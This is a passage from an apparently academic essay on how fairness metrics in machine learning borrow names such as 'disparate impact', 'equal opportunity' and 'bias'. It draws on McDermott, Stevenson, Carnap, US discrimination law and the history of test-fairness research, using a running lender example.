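The complaint about names is much older than fairness research. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) made fun of himself and his colleagues in artificial intelligence. Paine (2009), in a commentary with the same title, summarizes the three mistakes McDermott attacked. Researchers named parts of their programs after what they hoped the programs would do. They assumed that their problems would disappear if the parts of a program could communicate in natural language. And once they had found the faults in the first version of a program, they acted as though they had already written the second.

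McDermott called the hopeful names *wishful mnemonics*. A mnemonic here is a name in the code that reminds the programmer what something is for. In a passage quoted at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he writes that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advises calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone can be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

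The essay *Truly Part of You* quotes another of his examples. A program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. After the programmer renames the second symbol G1073, the stored fact becomes that happiness is a G1073, which "looks much more dubious". The program works exactly as it did before, so the reader had supplied the meaning that was lost with the name.

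McDermott therefore adds a test and a burden of proof to the idea of a suggestive definition. Both apply to the company in front of the judge. Suppose the company announces that its lending satisfies G0034. The judge will ask what G0034 is, and the company will explain that it approved the same share of applicants in each group. The judge will then ask why that matters in this case, which the judge might never have asked if the company had said "fairness" instead of G0034.

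The test doesn't show that the formula is unimportant, because the company might have an excellent answer. It also works somewhat differently for fairness than for understanding. A programmer who doubts that G0034 implements understanding can run the program on a new sentence and see what it does. An equation can't be checked for fairness by running it, so people have to try it on cases, such as the lender that draws lots, and argue about the results.

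Melanie Mitchell extends the point from programs to the tests used to evaluate them. She observes that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test. Her examples include the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset" and the "General Language Understanding Evaluation". By 2021 the best systems had outscored people on these tests, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell objected that the tests covered only limited versions of the skills, and that a system could do well on many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. Language models have improved enormously since then, but the inference from those scores to general reading ability is no sounder. Fairness metrics are also named after what their makers hope they measure, so a good score can similarly lead people to announce that a system is fair.

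### Stevenson's true culture

McDermott worried that names exaggerate what a program can do. "Fair" also expresses praise. The philosopher Charles Stevenson (1938), in *Definicje perswazyjne*, the Polish translation of his essay "Persuasive Definitions", describes how people, consciously or not, use definitions to change what others favour. A *persuasive definition* gives a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while leaving its emotional force largely unchanged.

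Stevenson imagines a community in which "cultured" just means widely read and acquainted with the arts. People come to admire these qualities, so the word turns into a compliment. They start applying it loosely to anyone they admire for similar reasons, and its content becomes vague. Then someone who cares more about imaginative sensitivity declares that imaginative sensitivity is the true meaning of "culture". Nobody had used the word that way before, but listeners who accept the definition will tend to transfer their admiration from the well-read to the imaginative. Because the word was already vague, they may not notice that anyone has influenced them.

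*Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells another of Stevenson's examples, in which two people disagree about whether a mutual friend is cultured. One says no, because the friend falls short in education, conversation and literary references. The other points to the friend's imagination, sensitivity and originality, and says the friend is far more deeply cultured than most people. Both could be right about every quality they mention. Two auditors could have the same argument about our lender. One would point to its equal selection rates and the other to its lottery, and each would insist that this is what "fair" really means.

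Stevenson thinks it naive to dismiss such an argument as a mere question of definition. When nineteenth-century critics said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet", they were using the word narrowly, and readers had to decide whether to join them in denying Pope an honoured title. Deciding this well required knowing Pope's work, so the choice was not arbitrary. By the same reasoning, "that's just how we define fairness" is a poor answer to an applicant who objects to a lottery. The applicant can let the researcher define a symbol freely without agreeing that the lottery deserves the praise implied by the word "fair".

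The formulas in fairness papers are often not persuasive definitions in Stevenson's sense. He recognizes that a scientist who introduces a term also directs people's interest towards something, but he doesn't call a definition persuasive if it mainly serves to classify, appeals only to interests such as curiosity, and doesn't imply that it is the only legitimate classification. Hedden's list of eight criteria easily counts as classification. A company that tells customers its product is "provably fair" because it meets one of those criteria comes much closer to persuasive definition. Both can use the same formula, so we can't tell which kind of definition it is by inspecting the formula.

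Stevenson objects to persuasion disguised as logical analysis, but he doesn't think persuasive definitions are less respectable than others. A researcher could openly propose that people reserve the word "fair" for lending with equal selection rates, and give reasons. The researcher would be trying to change people's minds about fairness, and readers could judge the reasons.

### Whether the names mislead anyone

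McDermott, Stevenson, and Lipton and Steinhardt all make the psychological claim that names change readers' beliefs or attitudes. They support it mostly with examples. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a European Parliament report that considered rules for the event that "robots become or are made self-aware", and think anthropomorphic language in research papers was probably partly to blame. They also note that investors took an interest in chatbot companies while papers and the press were describing chatbots in human terms, but admit it's hard to tell which caused which. They give no example of anyone being misled about fairness.

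The headlines that Melanie Mitchell collected are better evidence, since they repeat the names of the benchmarks almost word for word. But journalists had another reason to write them, because the systems had scored higher than people and a headline about computers beating humans would have been attractive whatever the test was called.

Careful wording in a paper may not prevent others from overstating its results. In one of Lipton and Steinhardt's examples, Kaiming He and colleagues properly qualified their claim of human-level performance on a specific image classification task, but popular articles still reported that image classifiers were "surpassing human abilities". Journalists and policymakers may likewise leave out a researcher's caveat about the limits of a fairness formula.

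An experiment could test the claim fairly easily. Researchers would describe the lender that draws lots to two groups of readers, telling one group that the lender "satisfies demographic fairness" and the other that it "has equal selection rates". Both groups would then say whether rejected applicants had grounds for complaint and whether a regulator should look further. If the names matter, the answers should differ. Neither Lipton and Steinhardt nor Melanie Mitchell reports such an experiment. Their claim that names have misled policymakers is plausible but remains a conjecture.

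The logical part of the complaint doesn't depend on the result. A paper that gives no reason to connect the two meanings of "fair" gives no reason to think its formula is about fairness, even if every reader keeps the two meanings apart.

### Borrowed words in other sciences

Researchers who call their formulas "fairness" can reply that every science borrows words. In physics, the work done on an object is the force on it multiplied by the distance it moves in the direction of the force. By this definition, a porter who holds a suitcase still for an hour does no work on it, although holding it is work in the ordinary sense. The borrowing is harmless because employers don't use the physics definition to decide whether to pay porters.

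The word "significant" has caused more confusion. In statistics it means roughly that a result at least as extreme would be unlikely if there were no real effect. An effect can be significant in this sense and still be too small to matter. In 2016 the American Statistical Association issued a statement warning, among other things, that statistical significance doesn't measure the importance of a result. Textbooks had printed the exact definition next to the word for decades, but this hadn't prevented the confusion.

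These examples suggest that a researcher who uses this defence has to show either that readers won't rely on the word's everyday meaning or that no harm results if they do. The defence looks weaker for "fairness" than for "significant" on both counts. People use the fairness formulas to evaluate decisions about loans, jobs and bail, and the people affected care about fairness in the everyday sense.

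The defence also conflicts with how researchers usually motivate their formulas. Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, begin with discrimination in bail, lending and hiring, and present mathematical definitions as a way to measure and reduce it. That is a sensible reason to be interested in the definitions. But if "fairness" is only a label, the harm of unfair treatment can't be a reason to care about whatever has the label, just as the dignity of labour isn't a reason to care about the physical quantity called "work".

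Even careful writers like Foulds and Pan slip between the two meanings. They define statistical parity with a tolerance ε, which for a yes-or-no decision is the largest allowed difference in selection rates, and write that "a smaller value of ε corresponds to better fairness". Our original lender, which applied the same threshold to everybody, had a difference of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The lender that draws lots in one group has a difference of 0, so on this reading it is the fairer lender. For a similar measure, the ratio of the two selection rates, they write instead that higher scores mean "increased parity", which is unobjectionable because it only describes the arithmetic.

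Elsewhere they state the missing condition themselves. Improving a system's score makes the system fairer only "to the extent that the chosen metric successfully encodes" what it means to be fair. Keeping this condition in mind lets a reader interpret "better fairness" correctly, but a reader who goes straight to the definition won't see it.

### An exact concept in place of a vague one

A more ambitious defence accepts that the formula is meant to relate to ordinary fairness. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. He required the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to be used in most of the same cases, exact, fruitful (helpful in stating general laws or theorems), and as simple as the other three requirements allow.

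Carnap's example was "fish". The everyday word once covered whales and other animals that live in water. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, because they could make many more true generalizations about the narrower class. The new concept doesn't match the old one exactly, and Carnap didn't think it should, since an exact match would be just as vague.

The fairness formulas easily meet the requirements of exactness and simplicity. They have also been fruitful, at least for mathematicians, who have proved many theorems about them. Similarity is harder to establish, because a researcher first has to identify which everyday idea the formula replaces, since "fair" can describe a procedure, a distribution or a person's conduct. The researcher then has to check whether the formula gives acceptable answers in clear cases.

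Some researchers compare their formulas with judgements about cases, which is what an explication requires. Hardt and colleagues did so with the perfect predictor and with two situations that even their own criterion can't tell apart. Lipton and Steinhardt's charge that researchers bring in connotations without argument is therefore too sweeping if it applies to the whole literature. It better fits a paper that adopts equal selection rates as "the fairness constraint" and then speeds up an algorithm.

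Redefining "fish" to exclude whales gave no one grounds for complaint, but replacing "fair" with "has equal selection rates" ignores the complaint of the creditworthy applicant who lost the lottery. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept can amount to changing the subject. Defenders of explication usually answer that this is fine if the new concept serves the purpose better. To defend a fairness formula this way, its author has to name the purpose. Equal selection rates may work well for helping an auditor detect large differences that need explaining, but the lottery shows that they aren't good enough for telling applicants whether they have a legitimate complaint.

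Explication also allows several exact replacements for one vague word, each for a different purpose. This suits a literature with dozens of criteria, but it means that an author who reports that "the algorithm is fair" also has to say which replacement they are using and for what purpose.

### A formula as a measurement

Perhaps the formulas only measure fairness and don't define it. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach develop this idea in "Measurement and Fairness" (2021), using methods from the social sciences. For example, researchers can't observe a teacher's effectiveness directly, so they infer it from evidence such as pupils' test results. The inference relies on assumptions, which researchers can examine by asking whether the measurement is *valid*, meaning that it captures what it is supposed to.

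This defence treats the formula as a measurement of fairness, which means the formula can be wrong. If a thermometer shows 10 degrees in boiling water, we conclude that it's broken. But if fairness is stipulated to be equal selection rates, no case of equal rates can count as unfair, and the lender with the lottery can't be a counterexample. Researchers who want to say they are measuring fairness should therefore stop calling their formulas "definitions of fairness".

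Jacobs and Wallach describe several kinds of validity, and three of them are easy to apply to the lender:

- *Content validity* is about whether a measurement covers the relevant parts of the concept. Equal selection rates leave out how the lender chose among applicants within each group.
- *Convergent validity* is about whether it agrees with other measurements of the same thing. Hedden's eight criteria disagree about the original lender.
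- *Consequential validity* is about what happens when people use it. A lender that equalizes its rates by drawing lots in one group distorts its own repayment records, to that group's disadvantage.

Studies like this can be informative even when the result is disappointing. Lipton and Steinhardt praise a 2016 paper by Danqi Chen, Jason Bolton and Christopher Manning that examined a test of "reading comprehension" based on news articles. Chen and colleagues found that a system could answer 73% of the questions by looking at a single sentence, and that only 2% required several sentences. The remaining 25% were ambiguous or contained errors. These findings showed that the test measured much less than its name suggested.

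It's harder to do the same for fairness, because people agree less about what fairness is than about what reading comprehension is. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" construct. They argue that researchers who seem to disagree about how to measure fairness actually disagree about what it is. If that is correct, Hedden's eight criteria may conflict because they measure different things, and none of them need be a bad instrument. But then researchers must defend a view of what fairness requires before they can establish that a formula is a valid measure of fairness.

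Foulds and Pan ask whether metrics that require equal selection rates are valid measures of fairness, and conclude that they are reasonable ones in at least some contexts. One of their arguments is that when two children have behaved similarly, sharing a single toy equally between them seems fairer than giving it to the one who behaved slightly better. They also borrow President Lyndon Johnson's image of a race in which one runner's legs are shackled. Removing the shackles halfway through doesn't make the race fair, because the other runner is already 40 yards ahead. Similarly, they argue, an accurate prediction of students' grades may not be a fair basis for admissions if poverty and racism have affected those grades.

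These are real arguments, and Lipton and Steinhardt could hardly accuse Foulds and Pan of relying on the name alone. But arguing that equal outcomes are sometimes *desirable* isn't quite the same as showing that the gap in selection rates measures unfairness. A valid measurement should rise and fall with the thing it measures. The runner's 40 yards seem to measure the unfair advantage in the race, because we know what caused the gap. In a lender's approval rates, the same gap of 30 percentage points might come entirely, partly or not at all from past injustice.

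Foulds and Pan also remark that "relatively few authors have explicitly defended" parity-based fairness, despite its widespread use, and that the simplest argument for it often goes unstated. This is probably the best evidence that Lipton and Steinhardt were right about the missing arguments, because Foulds and Pan themselves think the formula is sometimes appropriate.

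## Legal and moral words used as names for formulas

Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint about legal terms is easier to check than their complaint about "fairness", because courts and legislatures have defined the legal terms. Two of these terms come from Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts have read it as covering both *disparate treatment*, which is intentional discrimination, and *disparate impact*, which is the unjustified adverse effect of a neutral practice. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes how both terms came to be used as names for formulas.

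### Disparate impact

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a power company in North Carolina that required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs. Black applicants met these requirements much less often than white applicants. The company hadn't shown that the requirements were related to the work, and employees who had never met them were doing the same jobs well. The Court held that Title VII forbids such a practice, even if the employer means no harm, unless the employer justifies it by "business necessity".

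Congress wrote a version of this doctrine into the statute in 1991. A disparate-impact case has up to three stages:

1. The person suing shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have met its needs with less disparity.

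Selection rates serve mostly as an initial screen for adverse impact. According to the National Law Review, four federal agencies jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines' *four-fifths rule*, officials generally treat a selection rate for one group that is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count as evidence if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small.

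Suppose the lender from the earlier examples is an employer, and "would repay" means "would do the job well". It hires 50 of 100 applicants from the first group and 20 of 100 from the second. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so officials would probably look further. They might find that the employer chose people by testing them on part of the job, or that it required a diploma the work doesn't call for. The employer has a good defence for the test and a poor one for the diploma requirement, though the ratio is 0.4 in both cases.

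Computer scientists gave the doctrine's name to the ratio. Hardt and colleagues recount that Michael Feldman and colleagues proposed a condition for "limiting disparate impact" in 2015, and argued that it corresponds to the 80% rule. (Hardt and colleagues print the inequality the wrong way round, so that a classifier would meet the condition by breaking the rule.) A general version is the *p-% rule*:

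*q*_b / *q*_a ≥ *p*/100

Here *q*_a is the selection rate in the advantaged group and *q*_b is the rate in the disadvantaged group. The lender satisfies the 40% rule but no stricter one.

The formula has no term for the employer's justification or the alternatives the employer rejected, so the ratio is 0.4 however the law treats them. Lipton and colleagues point out that the law concerns *unjustified* impact, and that unequal outcomes don't always indicate unlawful discrimination. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised that an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose, a standard that former agency leaders dispute, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

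An employer can also lose a discrimination case despite an excellent ratio of selection rates. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates for promotion in a state agency passed a written test at about 68% of the rate for white candidates. The state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates, so a ratio computed from the final decisions would have shown no disadvantage to Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this result was no defence to a complaint about the test, because Title VII protects the individuals whom the test had eliminated.

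### Disparate treatment

Disparate treatment is about intent. The doctrine covers an employer who openly rejects people because of their race, and also one who does so through a *proxy*, a feature that stands in for race. Lipton and colleagues give the example of literacy tests, which officials in the American South used to stop Black citizens from voting.

The formula given this name depends only on whether the model uses group, *A*, as an input. If *X* is everything else in an applicant's file, a model of the form *Ŷ* = *f*(*X*) passes and a model of the form *Ŷ* = *f*(*X*, *A*) fails.

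Lipton and colleagues show how little this excludes. Suppose someone can work out an applicant's group from the rest of the file, so that *A* = *g*(*X*) for some function *g*. Then any rule that uses group can be rewritten as a rule that doesn't:

*f*(*X*, *A*) = *f*(*X*, *g*(*X*))

A bigoted loan officer might approve people in the first group if they score above 0.5, but people in the second group only if they score above 0.9. Nobody in the second group scores above 0.8, so none of them gets a loan. If the two groups live in different postcodes, the officer can replace "second group" in the rule with a list of postcodes and make the same 200 decisions. The new rule satisfies the formula, but Lipton and colleagues say of such cases that it should be "no less legally suspect" than the old one.

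A decision can satisfy the formulas named after disparate treatment and disparate impact and still be disparate treatment under the law. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had given its firefighters promotion exams, and white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The city threw out the results, partly because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city had acted on the basis of race without strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. But the city's decision can be written as a function that takes each candidate's file and always returns "not promoted". This function doesn't use race as an input, and its selection rate is zero in every group, so it satisfies both formulas.

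A model can use group membership without any ill intent. Suppose gaps in employment predict loan default among men but not among women, whose gaps mostly reflect time spent caring for children. A model without sex as an input may penalize women for these gaps, and adding that input can prevent this. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* cites several writers who argue that algorithms may be fairer if they can use group membership. Lipton and colleagues observe that disparate treatment is illegal by definition, while the legality of using group membership as an input is debated.

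That debate affects a family of methods that Lipton and colleagues call *disparate learning processes*. The designer uses group membership while fitting the model, usually to bring the groups' selection rates closer together, but removes it from the inputs before the model makes predictions. These methods satisfy the formula by construction. Their predictions can still depend on group membership through proxies. In one hiring simulation, Lipton and colleagues found that such a method favoured applicants with long hair.

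To find intent, one has to look at the people who built or chose the model. Hedden doubts that it makes sense to speak of an algorithm's motivating reasons. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, suggests comparing outcomes between groups as a way of "smoking out" people who discriminate through proxies. A gap in outcomes is then a reason to ask how and why someone chose the criteria, but it isn't enough to tell.

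### Equality of opportunity

Philosophers have long distinguished an open competition from an equal one. In an example Bernard Williams gave in 1962, a society honours its warriors and has always recruited them from wealthy families. Reformers then open the selection to anyone who can pass a test of strength. The wealthy families still supply nearly all the warriors, because other people are too undernourished to pass. Williams thought it would be hollow to say that the poor now had equal opportunity.

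John Rawls made a similar distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A society has "careers open to talents" if anyone with the right abilities may apply for any position. His *fair equality of opportunity* also requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects of success, whatever social class they were born into. This requirement applies to schools, inheritance and other basic institutions, and it covers a person's whole life.

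*Relative notions of fairness* calls this the broad view of equality of opportunity. On the narrow view, a decision maker should treat people similarly if they are similar at the time of the decision. A college that ranks applicants by their current grades follows the narrow view. On a middle view, the college should discount differences in grades that result from past injustice or misfortune. The economist John Roemer has described the disagreement as one about when the competition starts. Someone who thinks it starts at birth will be much less satisfied with a fair entrance exam than someone who thinks it starts with the exam.

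Hardt and colleagues used "equal opportunity" as the name of an equation:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = 1)

Hardt and colleagues use "equal opportunity" as the name for a formula that sets the true positive rates in two groups equal. They cite no philosophical work on equality of opportunity, but they mention a 2016 White House report that called for "equal opportunity by design" in areas such as credit scoring.

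Williams's warrior society, a standard example of unequal opportunity, satisfies the formula called "equal opportunity." If there is room for everyone who passes the test, every person strong enough to be a warrior becomes one, so the true positive rate is 1 among both rich and poor.

Our original lender meets it too, with a rate of 0.8 in both groups (40 of 50 and 16 of 20). These rates would be the same if any of the following explained why only 20 people in the second group would repay:

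- The second group consists of students, who will have more money in a few years.
- The town gave the second group's children much worse schools, and as adults they earn less.
- The lender itself charges the second group higher interest, which makes the loans harder to repay.

The equation compares only people who would repay now, so it leaves out anyone whom an injustice has made unable to repay. In the schools example, suppose that with equal schooling 50 people in the second group would repay, including the 20 who would repay now. The other 30 are among the 80 who wouldn't repay now. The lender approves 16 of the 20 but only 4 of the 80, so it approves between 16 and 20 of the 50, or 32% to 40%, compared with 80% in the first group. If a further injustice left only 10 people in the second group able to repay, the lender could still meet the formula by approving 8 of them.

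The lender could reasonably reply that it didn't run the schools, and that lending to people who can't repay would help nobody. The chapter calls it extreme to require a bank to lend as though centuries of oppression had never happened, and on the broad view taxpayers pay to correct unequal starts. But the reply shows at most that the lender isn't to blame, not that the second group has had equal opportunity.

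The formula comes closer to capturing the narrow view, which also ignores the past, but the two can conflict. If one threshold for everybody gives creditworthy people in one group a worse chance, Hardt and colleagues recommend setting a separate threshold for each group. Two applicants with the same score can then get different answers because they belong to different groups, which, according to the chapter, violates the narrow view. The chapter concludes that equal error rates have no direct relationship to any single moral principle, though they capture something of both the narrow and middle views. Hardt co-wrote the textbook, so this conclusion comes partly from one of the formula's inventors.

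The name can also mislead people about costs. Using a sample of credit scores from 2003, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a lender would keep 92.8% of its maximum profit under "equal opportunity" and 69.8% under demographic parity. They wrote that "equal opportunity fairness" therefore cost less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. That is right for the formulas, but a policymaker could mistake the 7.2% loss of profit for the cost of equal opportunity in Rawls's sense, which would also include spending on schools.

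Hardt and colleagues warn in their conclusions that meeting their criterion isn't a conclusive "proof of fairness", and that violating it doesn't prove unfairness. They recommend using the measure to find possible problems that need investigation.

### Discrimination and bias

"Discrimination" has two ordinary meanings. It can mean telling things apart, which is what a classifier is for, and statisticians praise a model for its "discriminative power". It can also mean wrongfully disadvantaging people because of their group. Hardt and colleagues added a third meaning when they offered to adjust any predictor so as to "remove discrimination according to our definition". In this sense, a predictor discriminates if it violates their criterion.

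The formula leaves out whatever makes discrimination wrong, and philosophers disagree about what that is. *Relative notions of fairness* describes six accounts. The wrong may lie in using irrelevant traits, relying on crude generalizations, acting from prejudice, demeaning people, penalizing them for what they can't control, or adding to an injustice they have already suffered. According to the chapter, none of the six is complete. A lender that made everyone in one group apply at the back door would demean those applicants even if its error rates were identical for both groups.

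"Bias" also had several meanings already. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish *statistical bias*, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from *societal bias*, in which the data accurately record objectionable social arrangements. Suppose that many people in the second group have repaid informal loans from relatives and neighbours, and that no credit file includes these loans. The lender's records then understate how reliable these people are, which is statistical bias. If the records are accurate and the second group is less able to repay because employers refuse to hire its members, the bias is societal. Better data can correct the lender's records in the first case, but wouldn't change the employers' hiring in the second.

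| Name | Older meaning | Formula that took the name | What the formula leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disparate impact | A practice has an unjustified adverse effect on a group | The ratio of selection rates | The particular practice, its justification and the alternatives |
| Disparate treatment | Intentional discrimination, including through proxies | The model takes group as an input | Intent |
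| Equality of opportunity | Equally able and willing people have equal prospects (Rawls) | Equal true positive rates | Why fewer people in one group qualify |
| Discrimination | Wrongful disadvantage because of group | Violation of a criterion such as equalized odds | What makes the disadvantage wrong |
| Bias | Prejudice, or systematic error in an estimate | A gap between groups in some measure of performance | Whether error, injustice or something else caused the gap |

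### One formula under several names

One formula can also have several names. Hedden's footnotes list three other names for separation, the condition that false positive and false negative rates are equal across groups. Hardt and colleagues call it "equalized odds", Chouldechova calls it "error rate balance", and Richard Berk and colleagues call it "conditional procedure accuracy equality".

"Equalized odds," "error rate balance" and "conditional procedure accuracy equality" are names for the same formula. A reader who met them in different papers might think they referred to different ideals, since "equalized odds" suggests a fair game and "error rate balance" suggests careful bookkeeping. Someone who finds equalized odds more appealing than conditional procedure accuracy equality can't be basing that preference on the formula.

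Hardt and colleagues also used both moral and technical names in a single paper. They called equal true positive rates, a criterion they proposed, "equal opportunity", and they called sufficiency "matching conditional frequencies". They regarded sufficiency as a sign that a score predicts well, not as a protection against discrimination. Someone who preferred sufficiency could have called it "equal treatment of equal risks" and given equal true positive rates a technical name.

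Lipton and colleagues renamed the two formulas that had been named after legal doctrines. They call equal selection rates *impact parity*, and they call it *treatment parity* when the model doesn't take group as an input. They wanted to keep the formulas distinct from the doctrines that inspired them, because a method can satisfy a formula and still fail to meet the law's requirements or ethical aims. The new names make it possible to say, without the apparent contradiction the old names would create, that the loan officer with the list of postcodes achieved treatment parity and was guilty of disparate treatment.

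The new names still suggest more than the formulas guarantee. "Impact parity" sounds as though the decisions affect both groups equally, but equal selection rates don't ensure this. If borrowers in one group default more often and lose their homes, the same approval rate can do that group much more harm. "Treatment parity" sounds like equal treatment, but the loan officer didn't provide that.

Later writers seem to have accepted the reason for the proposal more readily than the proposed names. *Relative notions of fairness* avoids "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" because they are legal terms with more precise meanings, but it doesn't replace them with "treatment parity" and "impact parity". Hedden's 2021 list uses "statistical parity" for equal selection rates and gives "demographic parity" as the alternative. AI Fairness 360, a software package that IBM released in 2018, has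 a function named "disparate impact" that divides one selection rate by another. These are only a few examples, and testing this impression properly would require counting the terms in a large sample of papers.

### The earlier dispute over fair tests

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell, 2019) describes how researchers on educational and employment testing had much the same argument half a century ago. After the Civil Rights Act, people began to ask whether the tests that universities and employers used were discriminatory. In 1964, an Illinois examiner found that Motorola had discriminated against a Black applicant named Leon Myart, and that its five-minute screening test did not account for unequal backgrounds. The state's supreme court found that Myart had passed the test and declined to rule on whether it was fair.

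In 1966 T. Anne Cleary gave what Hutchinson and Mitchell describe as the first quantitative measure of test bias. Suppose a college plots its students' grades against their admission test scores and draws the single line that best predicts grades from scores. By Cleary's definition, the test is biased for a group if the line consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for its members. Cleary wrote that with this definition "there may be a connotation of 'unfair'", particularly if the predictions were too low. Cleary found little evidence of bias in the SAT, a college admission test, at three colleges. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get. This counts as bias under Cleary's definition, although the error is in their favour.

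Robert Guion, who worked on employment, wrote in the same year that unfair discrimination occurs when people with equal chances of succeeding at a job have unequal chances of being hired for it. Others soon objected to Cleary's approach because groups with different base rates could have very different error rates under it. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Robert Linn described equal positive predictive values without endorsing them. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered two pairs of conditions and endorsed neither.

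The table uses the lender's numbers to show how these proposals match today's criteria. For Guion's and Cleary's proposals, it uses the lender's risk scores, and each score is taken as the applicant's real chance of repaying.

| Proposal | Condition | Closest criterion today | Does the lender meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guion, 1966 | Equal chances of success bring equal chances of selection | Individual fairness | Yes |
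| Cleary, 1966 | One prediction line fits every group | Sufficiency of scores | Yes |
| Thorndike, 1971 | Equal ratios of selected to successful people | Equal ratios of predicted to actual positives | Yes, 1 in both groups |
| Cole, 1973 | Equal true positive rates | Equal opportunity | Yes, 0.8 in both groups |
| Linn, 1973 | Equal positive predictive values | Predictive parity | Yes, 0.8 in both groups |
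| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Equal true positive and true negative rates | Separation | No, true negative rates are 0.8 and 0.95 |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Equal positive and negative predictive values | Sufficiency of decisions | No, negative predictive values are 0.8 and 0.95 |

Cole's condition is the equation that Hardt and colleagues named "equal opportunity" 43 years later. Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no modern counterpart to Thorndike's ratio, but Hedden lists one and credits it to a 2017 paper by Thomas Miconi. Hutchinson and Mitchell also confuse two of the names in their history, once calling Petersen and Novick's first pair of conditions "sufficiency" although the formula beside it and a later table both show separation.

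Richard Darlington made the rival ideas easier to compare in 1971 by expressing them as correlations, which measure how closely two quantities rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose group and later success have a correlation of 0.2, and the test and later success have a correlation of 0.5. Darlington's four definitions then allow different correlations between group and test score:

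| Definition | Permitted correlation between group and test score | Related criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleary's | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 | Sufficiency |
| Thorndike's | 0.2 | None of the basic three |
| Darlington's third | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | Separation |
| Darlington's fourth | 0 | Independence |

A test that predicts success poorly may therefore be *more* closely related to group under Cleary's definition, but must be *less* closely related to it under the third. If the test predicted success perfectly, the first three definitions would all give 0.2. Darlington saw Thorndike's definition as a compromise between the definitions on either side of it, one that "may end up satisfying nobody". The definitions match today's criteria exactly only if the variables follow a joint normal distribution. Membership in one of two groups can't be normally distributed, so the matches are only analogies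 in the cases people cared about most.

These researchers also disagreed about what sort of thing could be fair. Cleary, who worked for a company that made tests, treated bias as a property of the test, while Thorndike, Cole and Linn treated fairness as a property of how someone used the test. The same issue arises for the lender, whose scores satisfy sufficiency but whose decisions don't.

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to the subject. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that work on quantitative definitions then seems to have stopped. By that time several people who had proposed formulas were saying that formulas couldn't settle the matter. Thorndike wrote that a judgement about fair use depends on one's values, and Linn wanted researchers to state the values implicit in their models. Novick and Petersen thought the criteria obscured the real problem,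 which was to find a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people. In 2001 Cole and Michael Zieky called the results of this research "ultimately disappointing" because nobody had found a generally accepted way to tell whether a test was fair.

Hutchinson and Mitchell think it was too unclear when to prefer one of the competing definitions to another. The participants' statements support this, but test makers had also found an easier problem, which was how to tell whether a single question is biased. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman proposed that a question is unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. This is separation applied to one question. Testers usually measure ability by the score on the whole test, which makes the check practical but unable to detect a fault shared by all the questions. They still use this method, called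 *differential item functioning*, to find questions to examine or remove.

Congress settled part of the dispute in 1991, when it banned *race-norming*. The US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, had begun in 1981 to report each person's test result as a percentile within that person's own ethnic group. Any single cutoff then produced equal selection rates. An employer who took everyone above the 80th percentile, for example, would select 20% of each group. The practice became highly controversial, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibited it. The same Act wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII. Congress thus made employers answerable for unjustified gaps in selection rates while forbidding the most direct way to close any gap. This combination would be very odd if "disparate impact" meant only a ratio.

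## Whether meeting a criterion makes a decision fair

A bank that reports equal selection rates, or a court that reports equal error rates, usually wants people to conclude that its decisions are fair. That follows only if every policy that meets the criterion is fair. The lender that ranks applicants in one group and draws lots in the other meets independence but is unfair, though few lenders would knowingly adopt that policy. Lipton and colleagues showed that a published method for making algorithms fairer can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

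### Hiring by hair length

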